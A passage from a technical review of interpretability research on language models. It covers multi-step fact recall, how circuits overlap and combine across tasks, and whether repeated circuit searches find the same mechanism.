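The formula can also fit almost any result, since it doesn't limit how much each route contributes. The inversion is evidence against a strict chain in which every entity becomes readable in order. It supports the alternative only to the extent that the early read-outs reflect something the model uses.

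### How much the read-outs can show

Read-outs from early layers are noisy. When a vector contains little information, the decoding run may produce text about a common entity, such as a country or a large city, that happens to be the answer. Biran and colleagues, whose set-up Liu and colleagues followed, copied each vector into every layer of the decoding run and generated three texts each time. For a 32-layer model, that gives 96 chances to name the entity from each source layer. Because the measure records the earliest success, a single chance match can determine the result.

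Liu and colleagues checked for this by discarding the 90% of generated texts least similar to the question. When they filtered across the whole dataset, the four-step gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 (5.76 for the answer and 5.93 for the bridge entity). When they filtered separately for each question, the gap was 0.78. The reversal remains with both filters, but its size depends on which one is used.

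The comparison also involves two different tokens, which makes sense because a chain would normally find the first bridge entity at the subject and pass it on to the end of the question. But an entity may be easier to read at one token than at the other. The vector at the subject token also represents the subject itself, and the decoding run may describe the subject instead of the bridge entity. Comparing both entities at the last token avoids this problem, and there the answer comes first in five of the table's six rows. That comparison is less relevant to the hypothesis, though, because a chain does not require the bridge entity to be readable at the last token.

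Even a reliable early read-out of the answer could reflect a guess. If a question ends by asking for an official language, the last few words are enough to suggest English. If English is correct, the answer will be readable before the model has identified the country. The model might still work through the steps and use the result to confirm or replace the guess. Liu and colleagues required the model to know each individual fact, but this requirement does not exclude questions the model could answer from part of the wording. Biran and colleagues had removed such questions.

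Liu and colleagues tested whether the early signals matter with a form of noising. They added random noise to the subject's vector at the input, copied one activation from this corrupted run into the clean run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last few tokens caused a larger drop than corrupting the subject token, and the drop grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, corrupting the last few tokens caused a much smaller drop than corrupting the subject.

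The two kinds of evidence therefore come from different models. Llama 3 shows the clearest inversion, but its early activations at the end of the question have little effect on the answer. In GPT-J those activations do affect the answer, but the average final answer never appears before the first bridge entity. The noising experiment also replaces everything in the activation that depends on the subject, so it cannot show that the early trace of the answer is responsible for the effect. A more direct test would replace that trace with one for a different answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

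Direct recall has some support from experiments that do not rely on read-outs. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* reports that GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer two-step questions when the wording of the first step was removed from the prompt, leaving the subject and the second relation. The fact itself remained in the model's weights. This is like a model completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". The result shows that the model does not need to be told how the subject and the bridge entity are related, but it might still infer the relation and use the bridge entity. The paper gives one example and no success rate, and the effect was much weaker in a model trained to follow human preferences.

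### Training a model that has to combine facts

In a pretrained model, it is hard to know whether a question and its answer appeared together in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. They built two-step training examples from 95% of the facts and included the remaining 5% only as single facts. They then tested the models on new two-step combinations.

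| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model with reused layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the two-step pool | In the two-step pool | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | In the two-step pool | Partial success, late in training | 97% |
| In the two-step pool | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model had learned all the single facts, but it could combine two of them only if the second had been used in two-step training. Longer training made little difference to the final two rows.

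The successful cases appear to use a chain. By layer 5, the logit lens could read the bridge entity at the token for the first relation, and the final answer then became more probable at the next token. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 vector for the bridge entity with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly after the replacement, and its success on new combinations improved at about the same time. Random noise in the same place did make the answer wrong. This is better evidence than a read-out alone because it shows that the later layers use the bridge entity and can do so whichever fact produced it.

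The failures have a similar explanation to the one Biran and colleagues proposed. When the model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers mostly convert that answer into an output, so the upper layers never have to look up the fact. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must look up the second fact from an internal vector. They can do this only for facts they were trained to look up in that form.

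Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation by changing how the model learned. They trained the upper layers to look up the remaining facts from internal vectors, which considerably improved performance on the failing cases without any new two-step examples. They also made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the weights used for the first lookup were available for the second. The table's last column shows the results for this shared-weight model. On natural-language facts, a model of the same design scored 79% when only the second fact lacked two-step practice and 66% when both did.

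These small models show that a chain can form and why it may fail to extend to facts the model knows. Ordinary pretraining may not provide as much practice as they had. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested models from 64 training runs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens of web text. The test used invented people and random years, so the models could not get the answer from associations in their training data. The prompt stated when three people were born. It then matched each of three more people to one of the first three with the same birth year, and asked when someone in the second group was born.

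Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Nearly every model stayed within five percentage points of that, although they answered direct questions about stated birth years almost perfectly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements.

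In this task, unlike those in MQuAKE, the model reads the facts from the prompt instead of recalling them from its weights. The result is also weak evidence about much larger models, which Allen-Zhu expects may well learn the skill. But it makes direct association a more plausible explanation for some of the correct answers that 8-billion-parameter models give to questions about real people and places. A model of this size can answer such questions without being good at combining arbitrary facts.

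### When the model writes the steps down

With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In Allen-Zhu's task, the model could first write that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and then look up Ann's year. This turns one two-step question into two single-step ones. The steps happen in order because the first intermediate answer is already in the text when the model starts on the next token. Each token still comes from a full pass through the network, in which several routes can contribute to it.

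Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, examined those routes in Llama 2 7B. They used questions about invented categories so that the model could not rely on memorised facts. One question states that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus, and asks whether Max is bright. The model writes out the argument one statement at a time. The researchers divided this process into ten smaller tasks, each of which involved choosing which statement to use next, copying it, or drawing an inference such as "Max is a tumpus".

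The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found several heads that wrote the correct next word at the same time. All were in the second half of the network, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. To find out where each head got the word, they followed its attention back to earlier tokens and identified the heads that had written information there.

The routes started at different places in the text. For instance, when the model infers that Max is a tumpus, it can take "tumpus" from the original question or from the sentence it has just written. Heads that used the model's own text appeared mainly at the two inference steps and at the choices just before them. Other heads took the correct word from the worked examples at the start of the prompt, where it had a different role.

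This is good evidence of parallel routes, but not of redundancy. Dutta and colleagues expected backup heads to obscure the effect of removing any one route, so they looked for all the routes at once without switching them off individually. The heads could therefore be redundant, additive or joint. They also conclude that the routes carry out different algorithms, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because several heads could perform the same copying operation on different parts of the text.

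Even when steps are written in order, the model may not depend on all of them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often try to answer directly from the question while also following the written procedure, and that the two routes meet in later layers. The survey also describes cases where a model makes an internal mistake at an early step but still gives the right answer, which suggests that another route supplied or corrected the answer.

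## Comparing circuits across tasks: are large circuits built from smaller ones?

If a model answers a two-step question by doing one step after the other, it might do each step with a circuit that it also uses for one-step questions. The larger circuit would then be hierarchical. Researchers look for this structure by comparing the circuits for different tasks. They often find shared components, but it is much harder to show that a shared component does the same job in each circuit.

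### Curves and cars

The best-known evidence that networks build complex parts from simple ones comes from image recognition. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network with neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Each neuron takes input from a small grid of outputs from earlier, cruder curve detectors. The weights from a cruder detector for the same angle are positive along the line of the curve and negative or near zero around it, so the neuron responds most strongly when short matching pieces of curve lie all along that line. Detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. Neurons in later layers use the curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

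Olah and colleagues used these weights to work out a procedure for detecting curves, then built a replacement circuit with every weight set by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, which is good evidence that they understood how the network combines simple features into a curve.

The car detector in the same network responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The weights show that it takes input from window and wheel neurons, but those neurons could share most of their own inputs, in which case they would not be separate circuits.

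In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since the network rarely needs to detect cars and dogs in the same place. Even a tidy hierarchy of features can therefore run through neurons that also belong to other hierarchies.

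### Testing for shared parts

In a language model, the analyst finds one circuit for a simple task and another for a task that might include it, then measures how much they overlap. Two common measures for circuits A and B are intersection over union (IoU) and intersection over minimum (IoM):

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoM = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If circuit A has 100 nodes and circuit B has 400, including all of A's, their intersection over union (IoU) is only 0.25 but their intersection over minimum (IoM) is 1, so IoM is the better measure of containment. However, IoM also tends to increase with the size of the larger circuit, because a circuit with half the network's nodes will include about half of any other circuit by chance.

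The analyst then has to check how the circuits function. One test, cross-task faithfulness, measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. A second test is to combine two circuits and see what the combination can do.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports the best-known case, a 78% overlap (25 of 32 attention heads) between the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One is the name task. In the other, the model reads a list containing an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, then has to give the colour of one of them. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated item and uses it to steer the heads that copy the answer, away from the wrong name in the name task and towards the right object in the colour task.

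*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes the interventions in that study as evidence of shared computational steps, but cautions against assuming reuse in other settings. The two tasks are also similarly complex, so neither is obviously part of the other.

### A baseline for overlap

Judging the overlap between two circuits requires knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks share. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned grammar and word meaning, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five required facts or reasoning, such as tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85%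 of the model's performance on the task. On average, these circuits contained between 0.71% and 3% of a model's connections.

The table compares their results with two reference points. The first row is a calculation for randomly chosen connections. The last row is only a rough guide because it comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which used different models and kept the top 5% of connections.

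| Circuits compared | IoU of connections |
|---|---|
| Two random sets, each with 2% of connections | About 0.01 |
| Typical pair of different tasks (median) | 0.11 |
| Names, coloured objects and objects in boxes (average) | 0.27 |
| Capital of a country and country of a capital | 0.43 |
| Variants of one task (averages) | 0.30–0.66 |

Nearly all the overlaps between tasks were well above chance, even where the tasks shared no obvious step. Above-chance overlap is therefore weak evidence of a shared part. The evidence is stronger for the name and coloured-object circuits, because they also overlap more than the circuits for a typical pair of tasks.

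Some of the overlap comes from generic components. Every circuit included every MLP block, and most connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. These connections occurred at all depths, so they were not just an early stage that prepares the text. Hanna and colleagues consider this "MLP backbone" the main source of overlap. However, removing it shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the backbone can't explain all of the overlap.

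Some circuits appeared to contain others mostly because they were large. The large circuit for completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" included much of the circuits for several reasoning tasks, but those circuits included much less of it. It seems unlikely that naming a category involves those kinds of reasoning as steps. Overlap also depends on the level of detail at which circuits are defined. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific to their task.

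### Combining circuits for string operations

The string-editing operations that Mondorf and colleagues studied, in a transformer with 58 million parameters, are related by design. Given A B C, for example, six of them produce:

- **Copy:** A B C
- **Echo:** A B C C
- **Repeat:** A B C A B C
- **Reverse:** C B A
- **Swap:** C B A (on longer strings, only the first and last symbols change places)
- **Shift:** B C A

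To find a circuit for each operation, they trained a mask that either kept each neuron's output or replaced it with its average. The training rewarded masks that reproduced the model's behaviour with few neurons. They checked the method on small transformers whose circuits they already knew, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

Copying is the obvious candidate for a reusable part. The copy circuit was the smallest, with 13% of the neurons, so its IoM with another circuit is the share of its neurons that the other circuit includes. The third column gives the share that a random circuit of the same size as the other circuit would include.

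| Circuit | Share of copy circuit included | Share expected by chance | Accuracy on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 56% | 15% | 83% |
| Repeat | 42% | 20% | 90% |
| Swap | 54% | 16% | 65% |
| Shift | 55% | 16% | 16% |
| Reverse | 57% | 16% | 0% |

The overlaps in the table give only limited support to Mondorf and colleagues' description of the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others. They are well above chance, but no circuit includes more than 57% of the copy circuit. Overlap also does not predict function, since the repeat circuit includes the smallest share of the copy circuit and is the best at copying, while the reverse circuit includes the largest share and cannot copy.

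The repeat circuit must therefore be able to copy without most of the neurons in the copy circuit. Redundancy may explain this. The method favours small circuits and does not guarantee completeness, so if several neurons can do the same job, it may keep some of them in one circuit and different ones in another. Two circuits could then contain the same function but share few neurons.

When the researchers ran the copy circuit on other tasks, it mostly kept copying. On swap prompts, the similarity between its output distribution and the full model's was 0.64 across all positions, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. It never completed a repeat prompt correctly, although repeating only requires copying twice. The neurons outside the circuit may influence these results, because the researchers held them at their average values for the copy task, and those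 averages can carry information about which operation to perform.

More surprisingly, a circuit with the neurons of both the repeat and reverse circuits echoed correctly 78% of the time, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit. However, the combined circuit was less accurate on the original tasks, falling from 86% to 69% on repeating and from 96% to 10% on reversing. Combining the swap and reverse circuits gave 33% accuracy on shifting, compared with 7% for the swap circuit alone and 0% for the reverse circuit.

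Repeating A B and then reversing the result gives B A B A, whereas echoing gives A B B, so the echo result does not look like one operation feeding into another. A simpler explanation is that combining the repeat and reverse circuits restored enough of the model's ordinary echo circuit. The repeat circuit includes 50% of that circuit's neurons and the reverse circuit 46%, so together they include at least half and possibly nearly all of it. One could test this by adding to the repeat circuit either the same number of random neurons or only the reverse circuit's neurons that lie outside the echo circuit.

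*CircuitTree* criticises earlier work for combining only two or a few circuits and for judging success by whether the combination still performs the original tasks. Mondorf and colleagues did test combined circuits on new tasks, but the full model had already learned all of those tasks.

### Do complex skills contain simpler ones?

Two circuits can contain the same connections but join them into different paths. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares whole paths through GPT-2 small. It covers three skills that seem to build on one another: using information from the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and following the pattern of worked examples (in-context learning).

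They first rewrote each layer as an exact sum of 29 terms, including one for each attention head, one for the MLP block and one for each head's output passed through the MLP block. For each sample text, they then deleted connections one by one, as long as the model's top prediction stayed the same. Finally, they looked for paths that survived on the original text but not on two altered versions. For "chinese lesson 1.2: chinese", which GPT-2 small continues with "lesson", one altered version ended in "The" and so had no repetition to continue. The other contained only the last token. A path's score was

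score = (samples where only the original text uses the path) / (all samples)

and a skill's circuit consisted of the paths that scored above a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8.

The table shows the reported overlaps and those from three methods that search for individual connections. It includes a fourth skill, completing a range of years with a later year, which the researchers expected to use the previous-token skill but not the other two.

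| More complex skill | Simpler skill | Overlap of paths | Overlap with connection-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Previous token | 0.74 | 0.05–0.19 |
| In-context learning | Previous token | 0.81 | 0.05–0.14 |
| In-context learning | Induction | 0.63 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Later year | Previous token | 0.68 | 0.09–0.18 |
| Later year | Induction | 0.13 | 0.05–0.15 |

The pattern fits the expected hierarchy, but the measure is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues define it as the share of the first skill's paths that also occur in the second skill's circuit. To show that induction contains the previous-token skill, one would instead want the share of previous-token paths that occur in the induction circuit. The reported sizes also don't fit the definition. The in-context circuit for this comparison had 589 paths, so an 81% overlap would mean 477 shared paths, more than the 325 in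 the whole previous-token circuit. The calculation may count looser matches than identical paths, such as a long path that contains a short one.

The deletion experiments are easier to interpret. After the previous-token paths were removed, the model kept its original prediction on at most 8% of samples for induction and in-context learning, compared with 18–30% after 500 random paths were removed. After the removal of the 129 paths that belonged to the induction circuit but not the previous-token circuit, it kept its original prediction on 88% of previous-token samples, compared with 42% after the removal of 100 random paths. The simpler previous-token skill thus seems to depend on the shared paths and very little on the extra ones, which is what we would expect if induction adds to an existing circuit.

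However, the shared paths may still be generic components. The previous-token samples were only two tokens long, and most of the paths they revealed were in the first few layers. GPT-2 small may need those paths for almost any text. If so, they would appear in every complex skill's circuit without being specific to that skill. The thresholds also removed so many paths that the skill circuits could rarely reproduce the model's output on their own. The experiment therefore shows that the shared paths are necessary, but does not test whether they perform the simpler skill by themselves.

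### Models trained on grammars

Ordinary text does not come with a record of the steps needed to process it, so some researchers train models on artificial languages whose structure they know exactly. Such a language can be defined by a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Applying the rules repeatedly, starting from a single symbol, produces a sentence, and the rules used form a tree with the words at the bottom.

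A standard way to predict a missing word in such a sentence is the inside–outside algorithm. Let s be a stretch of the sentence and z a hidden symbol that might have produced it. The algorithm computes

inside(s, z) = P(words in s | z)

outside(s, z) = P(words outside s, z)

The inside pass moves up the tree, combining short stretches of the sentence into longer ones. The outside pass moves back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out interpretations that looked plausible locally.

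Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied transformers fully trained on context-free grammars. According to Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, they found attention patterns that resembled dynamic programming, the technique the inside–outside algorithm uses to solve small problems once and reuse the answers. Their analysis did not explain how a model learns this procedure or how the steps are divided among its layers.

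Parley addressed both questions with a grammar that has three levels of rules, in which each symbol becomes two or three others. The transformers predicted the last word of each sentence from the words before it. Some trained only on sentences where every symbol splits into three, so their trees all had the same shape. Others trained on a mixture of 1,872 shapes. Parley tested both groups on the all-threes shape, which about one in 10,000 sentences in the mixture had.

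The prediction error fell in stages, and Parley could calculate the level of each plateau from the grammar. A model that uses only the two words before the gap should reach an error of about ln 2 = 0.69 if it can identify the shape. With mixed shapes, the error should be about 1.21, because the model cannot distinguish a last word that completes a pair from one that completes a group of three. Models trained on the mixture settled near 1.21 and then dropped to about 0.69. By then, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could identify the hidden symbol above the previous group of three words. Each later drop coincided with another hidden symbol becoming readable.

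The two groups of models organised their layers differently. With a fixed shape, a three-layer transformer matched the grammar level by level, so after layer k a probe could make the best prediction possible from k levels of rules. With mixed shapes, Parley could not get a three-layer transformer to reach the lowest possible error. In 6- and 12-layer models that succeeded, the most abstract hidden symbol became readable around the middle of the network, and the prediction improved over the second half. This looks like an inside pass followed by an outside pass.

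These results are strong evidence about what the activations represent, and the match with the calculated plateaus is unlikely to be a coincidence. They are weaker evidence about circuits, because a probe can find information that later layers ignore, and Parley did not test whether changing the hidden symbols changed the predictions. Each layer of the fixed-shape model seems to solve one level of the grammar, so the model fits two of the structural categories, as a hierarchy of parts and as a chain with one step per layer. The same grammar also led to different layouts under the two training sets, so the tree in the data did not determine the structure of the network.

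### Hierarchical sentences without a hierarchical circuit

Pretrained models also seem to treat sentences with natural grammar differently from sentences that follow artificial rules about word position. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) tested six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on English, Italian and Japanese sentences. Some had ordinary structures, such as "a woman reads a chapter", and others followed rules impossible in human language, such as always inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word. After ten examples, the model had to classify a new sentence as following the rule or breaking it.

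For each grammar, the researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The selections overlapped more between two natural grammars than between a natural and a positional one. Ablating the neurons for natural grammars also harmed judgments of natural sentences more than ablating the same number of neurons for positional grammars. On positional sentences, the effects of the two ablations did not differ significantly in any of the three languages, so the ablation evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger on natural sentences than on positional ones.

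The neurons that mattered for grammar in natural English also mattered for nonsense sentences such as "a wug ungos the snorfle". Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to abstract structure and depend little on meaning or familiar words.

A flat rule could also explain this result. The researchers made the incorrect versions of natural sentences by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". In the English examples, every incorrect sentence ends in "a" or "the", so a model could reject them all by checking the last word. The nonsense sentences keep these articles, so the same check could work on them. The neurons might detect this or some other local word pattern. Even if the models do analyse the full sentence structure, the selected neurons form an unordered set, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how many mechanisms it contains.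 The experiment therefore cannot show whether any of these mechanisms is built from smaller circuits.

A flat procedure can also handle deeply nested input. For example, a program can use a single counter to check that brackets match, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.

### Deciding which nodes form a part

A circuit search returns nodes and arrows, but the analyst has to decide which nodes belong together. The chain A → B → C → D can be split into [A → B] and [C → D], or into [A], [B → C] and [D]. A chain of n steps can be split into consecutive groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so a ten-step chain has 512 possible groupings. They all have the same faithfulness and completeness because grouping doesn't change the nodes or arrows.

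Analysts can also group the parts of real circuits in different ways. In the name circuit, they can group the induction heads with the previous-token heads that supply them, which gives a familiar smaller circuit, or with the duplicate-token heads, because both types write the position of the repeated name. The first grouping makes the circuit look hierarchical, and the second makes it look like a sequence of stages with heads working in parallel.

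The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 seems to divide naturally into two pathways, one that detects heads facing left and one that detects heads facing right. Later neurons respond to either. But the two pathways inhibit each other at every step, and Olah and colleagues note that some information about the parts of a head reaches the later neurons without going through either pathway. Treating the pathways as separate parts leaves out both kinds of connection.

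Even with a mathematical measure of similarity, which tasks group together depends on the measure chosen. When Hanna and colleagues grouped their tasks by how many connections the circuits shared, three grammar tasks joined the year-comparison task before they joined the other language tasks. When they grouped the same circuits by how well each circuit performed the other tasks, all five language tasks formed their own group.

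Interventions can provide better reasons to prefer one grouping. Suppose an analyst proposes that [A → B] identifies the state in the Dallas question.

- **It should work alone.** With C and D ablated, B's output should still represent the right state for many different cities.
- **Its output should be interchangeable.** Replacing B's output with a value for Texas taken from an unrelated prompt should leave the answer unchanged, while a value for California should change it to Sacramento. If the answer also depends on how A reached Texas, the boundary is in the wrong place.
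- **Other circuits should reuse it as a unit.** A and B should appear together in circuits for other questions about states, and more often than in circuits for unrelated tasks. Removing them should damage the first group of tasks and largely spare the second.

The analyst should run the same tests on rival groupings such as [B → C], using tasks that weren't used to choose between them. If two overlapping groupings pass equally well, there may be no single correct way to divide the network into parts.

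## Repeating the search: does one network yield one circuit diagram?

Researchers usually search for a circuit once and publish the resulting diagram. A simple check is to repeat the search with different example prompts, another random seed or slightly changed settings. If the diagram describes the network, the second search should find the same structure, or one that differs in ways that affect function. For example, a circuit found on rare words might work better on rare words than one found on common words.

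Two circuits for one behaviour can also differ because the network has redundant routes and each search finds a different one, or because the search is noisy and keeps unimportant connections in one run that it drops in the next. The diagrams alone do not show which explanation is right, so researchers also test how well each circuit performs on the other's inputs.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

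Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, keeping the mix of word lengths the same, and built a set of prompts from each band. A fifth set, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The copying rule is the same in all five sets, so a difference between circuits cannot come from a difference in the task.

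ACDC, the greedy search algorithm, was run three times per condition, with fresh words each time. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and deleting any one of them from its model reduced copying accuracy to 0.44% or less.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. To find out whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. They then measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

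| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised connections helped the other conditions almost as much as their own, and 87–93% of them appeared in only one of the three runs. The bigger difference was between runs. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band in different runs had an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.385.

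The core of connections found in all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70M. The searches therefore differed in many of the connections they found, but the connections that most searches found were enough for the task.

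The researchers also copied the internal vector at the last word from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In models above 70M, the answer followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But according to the logit lens, the models settled on rare words later, 78–90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The reasons remain unclear.

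Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". They attribute it to noise in the search and to the many small circuits that are equally good. They say that showing the model itself has independent routes would require ablating several circuits together. A second complete route outside the circuit is unlikely, because deleting the circuit left almost no ability to copy. Any redundancy is more likely to be between individual connections within one mechanism.

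### Testing nodes or connections

Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the search selects only the connection from A to B. An edge-level test keeps that connection and corrupts what A sends to C and D, while a node-level test keeps all of A's output because A is in the circuit.

Whether a circuit appears to work can depend on whether it is tested at the level of edges or nodes. In Pythia 1.4B, the core found in all five conditions copied correctly about 12% of the time in the edge-level test and about 97% of the time in the node-level test. That is a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test at the level of nodes.

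Whether components A and B form a chain or two parallel routes depends on the connections between them, but a node-level test keeps those connections even if the diagram omits them. A high score on such a test is therefore evidence that the analyst has found useful components, but not that they are connected as drawn.

### Could these tests detect two mechanisms?

The failure to find specialisation means little unless the tests could have detected it. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not use of the table, while ablating MLP blocks impaired use of the table but not copying.

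The researchers then applied their circuit tests to those six models. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had an average IoU of 0.789 and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of only 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms competing inside a pretrained model could be harder to separate.

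A second experiment used subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a noun of the opposite number in between. Another 75 circuits gave a similar result. Connections specific to one frequency band provided 94–99% as much benefit on other bands as on their own, and connections found in most conditions matched the accuracy of the individual circuits. Only one model, Pythia 410M, had a statistically reliable advantage on the band used for the search, of just 1.9 percentage points.

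This experiment also helped explain an awkward result from the copying task. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In the agreement task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

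The study covers one family of models and one way of varying the input. It also counts a connection as the same wherever in the text the model uses it, so it would miss circuits that differ only in the positions they use or in the features inside a component. On the copying task, all five models did show a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 points on the original condition. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but zero ablation also brought the larger models close to chance, leaving little to measure.

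Other changes to the input do produce circuits that differ in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In the remaining seven, neither did. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object in a list but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

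The same study shows that one stable diagram can contain two mechanisms. The researchers mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, then ran a single search. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. By comparison, the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than having no circuit. Most of the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. An analyst who did not know the prompts were mixed might mistake the two mechanisms for parallel routes to one answer, when they handle different kinds of prompts.

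### Changing the nodes or the search method

Changing the search method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models using two scoring methods, relevance patching and EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an IoU of 0.56.

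They also measured how much circuits varied between examples of a task. With EAP-IG, components that appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit, compared with 4% when the nodes were neurons. By this standard, the coarse circuits are much more repeatable than the neuron-level ones.

But the coarse circuits, whose nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks, were repeatable partly because the same components appeared whatever the task. Deleting a task's own coarse circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Learned features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so they did not give circuits that were both repeatable and task-specific. Getting the same diagram twice is therefore weak evidence that it explains a particular task, especially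 when the circuit is coarse.

### Searching for a different circuit on purpose

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for circuits that differed. They trained a mask over the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. For the name task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, though that is about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit favoured the right name on every prompt.

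The researchers conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. Their own deletion results make this doubtful. If the circuits were redundant, the second should have preserved the behaviour when the first was deleted. Deleting the first left 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, along with the rest of the network, but the model then preferred the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names.

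One explanation is that both circuits need some of the 96 shared connections. Another is that the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In that case, the search may have assembled a mechanism that the intact model does not use. The scoring rule may also have been too easy to satisfy, since a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. The researchers found a circuit for the task with just three connections, and when they excluded any one of those connections, they could still find other good circuits.

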